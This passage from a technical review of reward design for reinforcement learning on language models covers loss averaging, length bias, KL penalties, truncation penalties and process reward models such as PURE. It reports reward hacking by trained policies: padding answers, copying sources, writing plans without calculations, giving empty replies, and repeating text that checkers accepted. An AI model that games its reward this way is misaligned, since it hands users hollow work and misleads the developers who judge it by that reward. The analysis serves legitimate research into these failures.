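Huang and colleagues remedy this by averaging over tokens separately within the right answers and within the wrong answers, then weighting each average by the number of answers on that side. In the example, this divides each right answer's sum by 500 and each wrong answer's by 1,000. The two sides balance again, and a wrong answer can't reduce the pressure on its tokens by being longer than the other wrong answers.

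They trained two models on two sets of maths problems for 500 steps, with 16 answers per question. The table gives average accuracy on six reasoning and coding benchmarks, first at its peak during training and then at the end.

| Model and training set | Per-answer average | Token average | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
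| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

The balanced rule had the highest final score in three of the four settings and the highest peak in two. Two of those three final scores led by less than 0.3 points, and the table doesn't report variation between runs. The abstract's claim that the rule "consistently" improves stability and final performance is therefore stronger than the results support. The most reliable result is that the token average fell about 5 points from its peak late in training on Qwen3-1.7B, on both training sets.

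Huang and colleagues explain the differences with two measurements of answer length. The per-answer average does more harm when lengths vary a lot, because it gives less weight to each token in a long answer. If wrong answers are much longer than right ones, the token average does more harm. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had more varied lengths and a smaller gap between wrong and right answers than Qwen3-1.7B. It mostly did better with the token average, while Qwen3-1.7B mostly did better with the per-answer average. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two models, which also had different token limits (2,048 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,192 for Qwen3-1.7B).

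The team also cites the training loss, which stayed near zero under the per-answer and balanced rules but drifted well above zero under the token average. This drift confirms that wrong answers were longer, but it isn't separate evidence that training suffered. At the start of an update, when every probability ratio is 1, the loss under the token average is the negative of the length-weighted average of the advantages, so longer wrong answers automatically push it above zero.

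### Noise, and the size of the stakes

One argument for the per-answer average is that long answers give noisier gradients. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 answers to one maths question from a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the variance of an answer's gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. Giving long answers less weight therefore makes the update less noisy. For a pair of answers with 100 and 1,000 tokens, by the paper's formula, the noise relative to the size of the update is about 1.7 times as large under the token or fixed-length rule as under the per-answer average.

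Their own rule weights each answer's sum by

(1/M) × (1/Tᵢ) / (1/T₁ + … + 1/T_G),

or by a milder version that raises the lengths to a power below 1. The weights always add up to 1/M, so updates don't shrink as answers grow. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO method reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps. With the new weights it got there after 375.

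He and colleagues call the rule unbiased, but their proof treats answer lengths as fixed in advance. In training, length depends on what the policy writes and is related to whether the answer is right. At full strength, the rule weights tokens within a group in the same ratios as the per-answer average, so a token in the 100-token wrong answer still gets ten times the weight of a token in the 1,000-token one. The rule corrects the overall size of the update but leaves the length incentive that Liu and colleagues described.

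A much larger study suggests that the choice has limited consequences for accuracy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves of accuracy against compute to estimate the ceiling each method was approaching. They considered the per-answer average and two forms of the token average. One form averages over all tokens in a batch, so a question with 10,000-token answers counts ten times as much as one with 1,000-token answers. The other averages over the tokens of each question first, so every question counts equally. They classify DAPO's rule as the second form, which matches its formula.

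Averaging by question had the highest estimated ceiling, and Khatri and colleagues adopted it. But they concluded overall that the averaging rule mainly affects how efficiently a model reaches its ceiling and barely changes the ceiling. Their training also forced the model to cut off overlong reasoning and give an answer, which would limit the damage from runaway length under any averaging rule.

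### Longer answers: bias or reasoning?

Liu and colleagues removed growth in output length that came late, after the reward had started to level off, and accuracy fell little or not at all. This is the best evidence that part of the extra length did not improve accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traces longer outputs largely to wrong answers. In its experiments, a supervised method that learned from right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one that learned only from right answers. The paper concludes that researchers have mistaken an effect of the training setup for learning to reason.

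Reflective language is weak evidence of reasoning too. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" in answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's answers contained reflection more often, but on 500 MATH questions the answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Answers can still grow without the per-answer average. They grew with the reward under Dr. GRPO, and Yu and colleagues saw length increase under the token average, although it stalled or fell for long stretches. Yu and colleagues argue that longer answers leave more room to explore, so training can find and reinforce more complex reasoning. Early in their training, the model almost never checked its earlier steps, but later it clearly did, in one case stopping to rethink the geometry of a tetrahedron problem. These are selected examples, but together with a rise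 from 30% to 50% on AIME, they make it hard to attribute all the growth to the loss.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained a range of open base models and found that response length and accuracy rose together across benchmarks in most cases. It also found runs in which responses grew only because the model repeated itself up to the length limit or wrote gibberish in a mixture of languages. Average length alone could not have distinguished these runs from the successful ones.

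*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in ordinary GRPO. Right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update, it says, so the pull towards short right answers roughly offsets the pull towards long wrong ones. It predicts a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies the limit on probability ratios to whole answers and so excludes far more tokens from the update. But average length is a poor measure of the bias, because it could stay the same while right answers get shorter and wrong ones get longer.

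*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers, where the per-answer average consistently favours shorter outputs, with training on only wrong ones, where it favours longer outputs. To test whether this bias could explain differences in accuracy, the paper repeated the experiments with Dr. GRPO's correction and found the same pattern of results. The averaging rule can therefore change the length of a model's answers, especially wrong ones, without much effect on its accuracy.

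## Rewards paid only at the final token

A checker can mark the answer to a maths problem right or wrong, but nothing comparable exists for a request such as "summarise this post". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses a reward model, trained on people's choices between answers, to give each whole answer one score. Lambert describes RLHF as one of three main parts of current post-training, alongside imitation of good answers and training on checkable tasks, and says it mostly shapes style. Training applies the score at the last token, as in the final rule, but the standard version of RLHF also includes a sum.

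### One score and many small penalties

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained their policies on the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, ρ is the original model and β sets the strength of the second term, the KL penalty. As in DPO, the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens:

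R = r − β × [log(π/ρ) for token 1 + … + log(π/ρ) for token n].

Each token's reward includes a KL penalty, −β log(π/ρ), and the last token also receives the reward model's score, r. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) logged these rewards in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* while reproducing an early OpenAI study of summarisation. In one summary, the end token received 4.50 from the reward model, and the other rewards were all KL penalties. If the log-ratios added up to 10 (an invented figure), their β of 0.05 would reduce the total reward to 4.0.

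The penalty keeps the policy's choices varied and its text close to the kind on which the reward model's scores are valid. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, where people judged only how positive or descriptive a text was, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

A reward model produces a number at every token, but training adjusts only the one at the end token. Huang and colleagues found that the others were almost always negative. In one example, the first six tokens had values between −4.47 and −7.04, and the end token had 0.65. Summing these numbers would penalize almost every extra token and teach the policy to stop early.

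### What the summed penalty does to length

The expected penalty for each token is β times the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at that point, which is never negative. If the divergence averages 0.2 per token and β is 0.05, 100 extra tokens lower the total reward by 1 point on average. This penalty resembles the negative step rewards that cause termination bias.

But the end token carries a penalty too. If the original model would stop at some point with a probability of 0.02 and the policy stops there with a probability of 0.9, the penalty for stopping is 0.05 × log(45), or about 0.19. Text that is equally likely under both models adds no penalty, however long it is. A policy can therefore avoid the penalty by writing what the original model would have written, at its usual length.

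By the formula behind DPO, the policy that maximises R gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r/β). If scores have the same distribution at every length, exp(r/β) has the same average at every length, and the best policy keeps the original model's mix of lengths. The summed penalty therefore pulls length towards the original model's level rather than towards zero.

A small length bias in the scorer can overcome that pull. Suppose 100 extra tokens raise the score by 0.1. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(2.5), or about 12, when β is 0.04, and by about 2.3 when β is 0.12. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found in a test with a known reward.

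The penalty doesn't guarantee good text either. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached total divergences of about 50 and 85, which at their β subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points from the reward. The reward model's scores more than offset this, so both runs had a higher total reward. Their summaries ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 chose them over human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

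Training on checkable answers often omits the KL penalty. *DAPO* leaves it out because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The only rewards left are the score at the final token and any length term the designer adds.

### The scorer's preferences become the policy's

When the reward is given only at the final token, an extra sentence increases the reward only if it raises the score of the whole answer, so splitting a thought into more steps has no value in itself. But the policy is still rewarded for adding any feature that raises the score, whether or not it makes the answer better.

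Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policies show this with copying rather than length. After training on 60,000 human labels, the policies copied 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of those in their news summaries straight from the source. Human labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The team had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Copying did keep most summaries accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news), but the team had wanted the policies to write summaries rather than extract sentences.

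For length, the classic evidence comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-made preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the score rose within each band. They also trained policies on a reward that ignored content entirely:

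1 − |n/L − 1|,

where n is the answer's length and L a target length. Language models simulating human annotators then compared each policy with the model before PPO.

| Preferences | Tokens before and after PPO | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
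| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit. Longer text doesn't automatically win. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave a win rate of only 48%, although those answers were longer than those from the policy trained on the length reward. Without the KL penalty, the length reward reached 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

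Raising PPO's KL weight from 0.04 to 0.12 cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the shorter answers won only 45% of comparisons with standard PPO. On RLCD, the same change barely affected length. An explicit length penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets.

The problem lay mainly in the reward models. Across the three datasets, the longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs, yet the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt was 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the pairs the models learned most confidently were those in which the longer answer was preferred. Balancing the data by length worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 53%, barely above chance, and on RLCD the correlation stayed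 at 0.62.

### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (2024) tried to remove the effect of length within the reward model. The model gives each response a quality score and a length score, and is trained so that their sum predicts people's choices. An extra training term pushes the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

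*ODIN* compared methods at equal answer lengths because the language models that judged the results might also favour long answers. The quality score had almost no correlation with length. At a given length, policies trained on it did better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when that training included a tuned length penalty or a cap on the score. A larger KL weight again kept answers shorter but lowered the win rate.

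Zero correlation with length is a crude target, though, because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2025 tests in which both length balancing and the two-score design lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences. On prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer, failures more than doubled.

Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. For each of a set of school maths problems, the researchers generated a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. They then had a model lengthen the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length.

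None of the five did. An older model based on DeBERTa was no better than chance at the normal lengths but usually picked the correct answer once it was longer, so it was mostly choosing by length and would reward a policy for padding. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, penalised the lengthened correct answer and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it, which would reward a policy for truncating its answers. The test scored fixed answers, so it doesn't show how far a policy would shorten its own.

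Part of the bias lies along a single direction in the reward model's internal representations. Fein and colleagues estimated this direction by averaging the difference between the representations of long and short correct answers, then removed it before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy on the short answers. It doesn't address other biases, which a policy can also exploit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text among the other features that can raise scores.

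Scoring against a written list of criteria doesn't remove the incentive either. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a case in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something in the answer. Longer answers met more of these criteria, and answers grew longer during training. Criteria for leaving something out showed no such link with length, but they carried little weight.

### Answers that never end

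If the score arrives at the end token, an answer without one has no valid score. Ziegler and colleagues faced an early form of this problem. To make summaries end at a line break between tokens 55 and 75, they cut the text at that break and gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a break in that range.

Huang and colleagues used the same method for the end token. Their policy always generated 53 tokens, the program discarded everything after the first end token, and a summary without one received −1. The trained policies learned to end their summaries within the limit. The rule treats all lengths within the limit alike, so if the scorer gives higher scores to more detailed summaries, the policy still has an incentive to fill the available space.

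A fixed score for unfinished answers works as a penalty only if finished answers score higher. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, their largest reward model gave −3.42 to a summary from the model before PPO and −1.66 to the human-written one, so a score of −1 for not finishing would beat both. The danger shrinks as the policy improves (the PPO summary in the same example scored 2.87), but a fixed penalty needs to be well below the scores that weak, complete answers receive.

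Endless answers can also start before reinforcement learning. Training programs fill short texts up to a common length with a padding token, which they ignore when training the model. Many use the end token for padding, so the model never learns from the real end tokens either and often keeps writing.

### Answers that hit the length cut-off

In reasoning tasks, the end token may be missing because the policy reached its length limit. The simplest treatment is to count such an answer as wrong, which in *DAPO* means a reward of −1 instead of 1. Yu and colleagues objected that this penalizes sound reasoning for its length and gives the model a confusing signal about which steps were good. It also encourages the policy to cut its reasoning short on hard problems, where reasoning less is the only way to avoid the penalty.

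They first tried leaving these answers out of the loss, which steadied training and raised accuracy. However, training still makes the tokens of a finished wrong answer less likely, while an answer that runs to the limit has no effect. On problems the policy usually fails, this discourages committing to an answer but not rambling until the cut-off.

The graded penalty restores a cost for length without a sudden drop. For an answer of n tokens, the penalty is

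- 0 up to 16,384 tokens,
- (16,384 − n)/4,096 from there to 20,480 tokens,
- −1 beyond that.

An answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5, so it earns 0.5 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. A correct answer that finishes within the limit always earns at least 0, so it scores higher than any wrong answer.

The penalty still gives the policy a reason to give up. A right answer scores 2 more than a wrong one, so a policy at 16,384 tokens gains from writing 2,048 more only if they raise its chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. Using the whole penalty zone requires a rise of more than 50 points. If all the answers to a question were wrong, their rewards would differ only by the penalty, so training would favour the short ones. *DAPO* avoids this by replacing questions whose answers are all wrong or all right.

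Lowering the token cut-off may do little by itself. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models*, training with a small token budget shortened answers only slightly. A relative length reward worked much better on easy problems. It adds a bounded bonus to a correct answer that is shorter than the average correct answer to the same question, and subtracts a bounded amount from one that is longer. Wrong answers get no credit for brevity, so giving up early earns nothing. By contrast, *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 finding that length penalties applied all the time can make a model's reasoning collapse.

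### Taking the last step's score as the verdict

A designer with a PRM can also apply the final rule by keeping only the last step's score. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team considers this reasonable for PRMs that estimate the chance of eventual success, but not for those that judge each step by itself. The fraction problem from the beginning shows why.

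The solution ends with "So x = 7", but the correct answer is 14, so a good estimator of success gives that last line a score near 0. The earlier mistake lowers the score because it led to the wrong answer.

A PRM that scores each step given the preceding lines can rate the same line highly, because that line follows from the faulty one above it. The last score then does not reflect the error. The Qwen team's ranking tests broadly fit this distinction, although the averages for individual PRMs were mixed.

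Even a perfect estimate of success doesn't show how the policy reached the answer. The Qwen team checked correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter model by hand and found faulty reasoning behind many of them, more often on harder problems. They then tested PRMs on 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. The table gives the average detection rate over four problem sets, one of which had only seven cases.

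| PRM | Errors found |
|---|---|
| 7B, Monte Carlo labels from the public Math-Shepherd dataset | 3.8% |
| 7B, human step labels | 38.2% |
| Qwen team's own, 7B | 53.9% |
| Qwen team's own, 72B | 58.1% |

A PRM that is better at picking good answers can be worse at finding bad steps. A PRM trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo examples did slightly better at choosing among eight answers than one trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples, with 65.9% average accuracy against 64.9%. But on a benchmark for locating the first error, it scored 40.1, against 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. A likely reason is that the model completing a solution can recover from a faulty step, so Monte Carlo estimation can label that step as correct. For its own PRMs, the team kept only the examples where Monte Carlo estimates and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was.

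With some PRMs, the result is close to the final rule even when the designer chooses another. For four of the PRMs the team tested, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions, so taking the minimum often meant taking the last score. The team interprets this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome.

All of these tests used finished answers, and the Qwen team notes that the best way to use PRMs in reinforcement learning remains unexplored. In training, the policy also chooses its last step. Rahman and colleagues' policy, for example, appended a problem it had already solved, so a last-step score would need a check that the final line answers the original question.

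## Rewards set by the worst step

A proof is invalid if any of its steps is invalid. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* applies this principle to a model's reasoning, treating a chain of steps as correct if and only if every step is correct. This principle implies that an answer should get the score of its worst step, which padding the answer with extra steps can't raise.

This rule had been used for ranking. Cheng and colleagues applied it to training in PURE, a method they published in April 2025 and presented at NeurIPS that year.

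### Credit up to the worst step

PURE changes the return that each step receives. If step w has the lowest score in an answer of n steps, the return from step t is

- the lowest of rₜ, …, rₙ if t is at most w,
- 0 if t is greater than w.

Every step up to the worst one receives the worst score, because those steps led the policy to it. Later steps receive nothing, because they no longer affect the minimum.

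Cheng and colleagues wanted to keep using standard training code, which adds up rewards, so they multiply each step's score by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), scaled so that the weights in an answer add up to 1. The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour low scores. The code then sums the weighted scores without discounting. In the earlier example with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, a temperature of 0.1 gives the mistake 98.8% of the weight, and the weighted total is about 0.306.

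| Return from | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (mistake) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| PURE, exact minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| PURE, T = 0.1 | 0.306 | 0.304 | 0.299 | 0.002 |

A higher temperature moves the rule towards the average. At T = 1 the total is 0.66, and a filler step scored at 0.95 raises it to 0.70, so filler can again dilute a bad step. At T = 0.1 the same filler adds only 0.001. In a test on one model, Cheng and colleagues got an average accuracy of 45.6% with T = 0.1, and 42.8% with either T = 0.01 or T = 1. This is weak evidence, because the T = 0.1 scores on all five benchmarks are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for a different training setup.

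The formula also depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. Suppose a policy has written two steps that score 0.9 and 0.8 and is about to write its last. A sound step scored at 0.9 comes after the worst step, so its return is 0. A faulty step scored at 0.3 becomes the worst step, so its return is 0.3. The update would then favour the faulty step, and it still would with T = 0.1, where the two returns are 0.19 and 0.30. If mistakes score below zero, the update favours the sound step, since a faulty step scored at −0.7 has a lower return than the sound step's 0. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues used gave negative scores to the wrong steps in their worked example, but a mediocre step with a positive score could still be favoured over a better one.

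### Planning instead of solving

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, the public collection of human step labels from Lightman's team. The PRM was good by the standards of the time, scoring 57.5 on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well models find the first mistake in 3,400 solutions to maths problems. The best open PRM in the original *ProcessBench* tests scored 56.5.

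The team then trained three policies, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Each policy wrote eight answers per problem, and the baseline for each answer came from the other seven.

Training with summed step scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, compared with 39.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Supplying the correct answers to a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

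One answer from training shows how summing rewards can steer a policy toward planning instead of calculating. The problem asked for the result of rotating one complex number around another. The first three of the nine steps planned the solution, and the other six carried it out with some mistakes. Before any baseline, the summed returns were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps and negative for all six calculation steps, with a low of −1.24. An update on these returns makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. With the PURE weights at T = 1, all nine steps had negative returns, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

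The policy trained on summed rewards learned to plan without solving. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but never put in any numbers. Gao and colleagues' policy had also collected reward for headings with no working under them, although it was a smaller model trained with a different PRM.

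### Results with the minimum

Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in per cent, for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
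| PRM, minimum, with correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training with the PRM alone worked about as well as training with a checker that had the correct answer to every problem. The PRM's published average of 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to be an error, because its five scores average 48.3%, the same as the checker's. However, training with the PRM took only about 30% as many training steps to match the checker's accuracy on MATH-500.

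The best result, 53.3%, depends largely on AMC23, a small test of 40 competition problems. This policy solved 33 of them, while the policy trained on correct answers solved 24. Without AMC23, its lead shrinks from 5 points to 0.6. The evidence for the combined reward is stronger on the other two models, where it led by 3.8 and 2.7 points and did better on four of the five benchmarks.

### Answers with one step, and with none

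An early version of PURE taught the policy to write its whole solution as one step. The PRM treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. Cheng and colleagues traced this to a baseline that subtracted an average from every step's reward. The subtraction penalises answers with more steps, as it did in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. Cheng and colleagues replaced this baseline with one computed over tokens and divided by the maximum answer length.

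The paper's example gives a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32 and asks for the length of the median to the base, which is 30. The policy placed the triangle on a grid with a right angle, which the problem does not allow, and got √545, or about 23.3. Because the answer wasn't divided into steps, the PRM gave a single score to the misplaced corner and a page of otherwise valid algebra. With separate steps, the misplaced corner could have had its own low score.

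The better baseline did not prevent a more drastic form of truncation. When the PRM was the only source of reward, the policy eventually replied with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and this failure ended every such run. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plotted, it began at about step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

The minimum cannot penalise a missing step, since it covers only the steps that exist. The PRM didn't correct for this because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening remark can't reflect that nothing else will follow. Cheng and colleagues concluded that such hacking is inevitable with this type of PRM, and that the practical remedy is to supply some correct answers.

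A later rerun supports part of that conclusion. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) used PURE's code to train the same three policies with two new PRMs, running each combination three times. Both PRMs started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same solutions. One learned from human step labels, and the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step.

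| PRM as the only reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Empty replies from about step 30 | Collapse before step 50 | Collapse after several hundred steps |
| No labels | One opening step, then a stop, from about step 100 | No hacking in 532 steps | No hacking in 532 steps |

The single opening steps were correct but did not solve the problem. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, the policy wrote that the absolute value gives two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped. The PRM scored this step 0.99. Because the reward was the minimum of the step scores, finishing the problem could have lowered it but not raised it.

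Two of the policies trained without collapse for about twice as long as Cheng's run did before hacking began, so a PRM-only reward does not always fail that quickly. The smaller of the two also beat training on correct answers by an average of 4 points on three benchmarks. Yet the label-free PRM was worse at finding mistakes than the best supervised PRMs, which suggests that a scorer's accuracy on a benchmark of existing solutions does not show how easily a policy can exploit it.

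To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third on the label-free model's judgements, using ordinary supervised training. With this PRM, the policy no longer gave empty replies, but it put its entire solution into one long step. The form of the hack seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method.

Providing correct answers for a tenth of the problems did not reliably help in the rerun. With the human-labelled PRM, every policy still collapsed, and one run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier than it had without those answers. Gadetsky's team tried only equal weights for the two rewards, so providing correct answers for more of the problems, or giving them more weight, might still work.

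### Worst moments in control

Control engineers also score behaviour by its worst moment when one failure outweighs everything else. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a standard approach to safety, the designer gives each state s a margin, for example a car's distance from the nearest obstacle minus the required distance. The value of a state is the lowest margin from there on under the best policy:

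V(s) = min(margin at s, the highest V(s') that one move can reach).

A value of zero or more means that the car can stay safe. A route with margins of 5, 4, −0.5 and 5 metres has a higher sum (13.5) than one with four margins of 2 metres (8), but using the minimum correctly rules it out because one margin is negative.

The equivalent of the empty reply under this objective is a car that never leaves the garage, which keeps a large margin. Engineers therefore often add a destination and look for a policy that reaches it while keeping the margin at or above zero. Correct answers play the same role in PURE by giving the policy a reason to do more than avoid mistakes. Merging is less of a problem in control because the designer usually sets the time between measurements and the policy can't skip one.

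The value also differs from PURE's return in that it depends only on future margins, so a sound step after a bad moment keeps its own value instead of dropping to zero. In the earlier choice between a last step scored at 0.9 and one scored at 0.3, this version would favour the 0.9 step wherever the designer puts the zero. However, it would also credit careful work after a mistake has already spoiled the answer.

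### Repetition that the checker accepted

Supplying correct answers can cause a different failure. In another run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's rewards while still supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems. Training went well for 360 steps. During this time, the wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than the right ones, but this did no harm because training discouraged wrong answers.

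At step 361, the checker accepted some long, highly repetitive answers that contained the correct result. Four updates later, accuracy and reward collapsed. Soon most answers, right or wrong, repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

Taking the minimum step score doesn't penalise filler, so the PRM gave the policy no reason to stop repeating sound steps. Nor did the checker, which rewarded the answer as a whole. The team tried giving no reward to answers that repeated long stretches of text, but the policy then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the test did not detect. The PRM had not learned to penalise such endless repetition because PRM800K contains none.

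### False alarms add up with length

A PRM sometimes gives a low score to a sound step. If the step scores are averaged, one such false alarm among many good scores matters little, but if the minimum is used, it determines the score of the whole answer. If each sound step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, a sound solution of n steps has no false alarms with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for 10 steps and 13% for 40.

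Suppose a sound step normally scores 0.9 and a false alarm scores 0.1. The expected minimum is 0.58 for the 10-step solution and 0.20 for the 40-step one, while the expected mean is 0.86 for both. The policy can therefore raise its expected reward by choosing a shorter method, leaving out justifications, or merging 40 steps into 10, even though its reasoning was already sound.

Real PRMs can have false-alarm rates of this size. The table lists the share of sound solutions in which Gadetsky's label-free PRM found no mistake, along with Zheng and colleagues' average step count for those solutions. The last column gives the per-step false-alarm rate that would produce each share if alarms were independent.

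| Problem set | Steps in a sound solution | Sound solutions passed | Implied false alarms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 89% | 2.3% |
| MATH | 6.0 | 72% | 5.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.7 | 55% | 6.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 7.4 | 48% | 9.4% |

Length is only part of the explanation, because the implied rate of false alarms per step also rises with difficulty. Omni-MATH solutions are shorter than OlympiadBench ones but pass less often. In training, the two effects would compound, since hard problems tend to need more steps and each step is more likely to raise a false alarm.

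*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tested how answer length affects reward models' verdicts on questions from 14 fields, including law and health. It grouped the answers by number of steps, from one or two up to 14 or more. As answers got longer, verdicts based on a PRM's lowest step score became considerably less reliable than those of models that judged the whole answer. Both kinds of model judged the same answers, so harder questions alone cannot explain the gap. Label noise may explain some of it, because another language model labelled the steps used to train the PRMs.

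Some alarms are hard to classify as true or false. About 15% of the solutions in *ProcessBench* contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues treat these as recoveries that a good scorer should accept, and found that PRMs did particularly badly on them, but Alibaba's Qwen team counted a PRM as successful if it flagged them. A policy deserves credit for noticing and correcting an error, but not for reaching the right answer by luck. Using the minimum step reward gives both kinds of solution a low score unless the PRM can distinguish them.

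If a PRM treats every step after the first mistake as wrong, a policy trained on the lowest step score gains nothing by correcting the mistake, unless it is also rewarded for reaching the right answer.

False alarms may matter less when a PRM only ranks answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that in this setting false alarms mainly require generating more candidates, while missed errors limit how good the chosen answer can be. In training, however, false alarms are more common in long answers, so the policy can learn to avoid length itself.

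No clean experiment has tested whether setting the reward by the worst step shortens sound reasoning. In the rerun, the policy that packed its solution into one step was trained with Cheng's published code, so the baseline repair had not removed every reason to merge steps. This result fits the arithmetic, but training with the other two PRMs led to different failures under the same code.

### A signal from one step at a time

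The minimum also ignores most of the PRM's step scores. Suppose three steps in an answer score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and the rest score 0.9. Correcting the worst step raises the reward by only 0.05, because the step that scored 0.15 then becomes the minimum. Correcting either of the other two first doesn't change the reward. Under the mean, each correction raises the reward by about the same amount, in any order.

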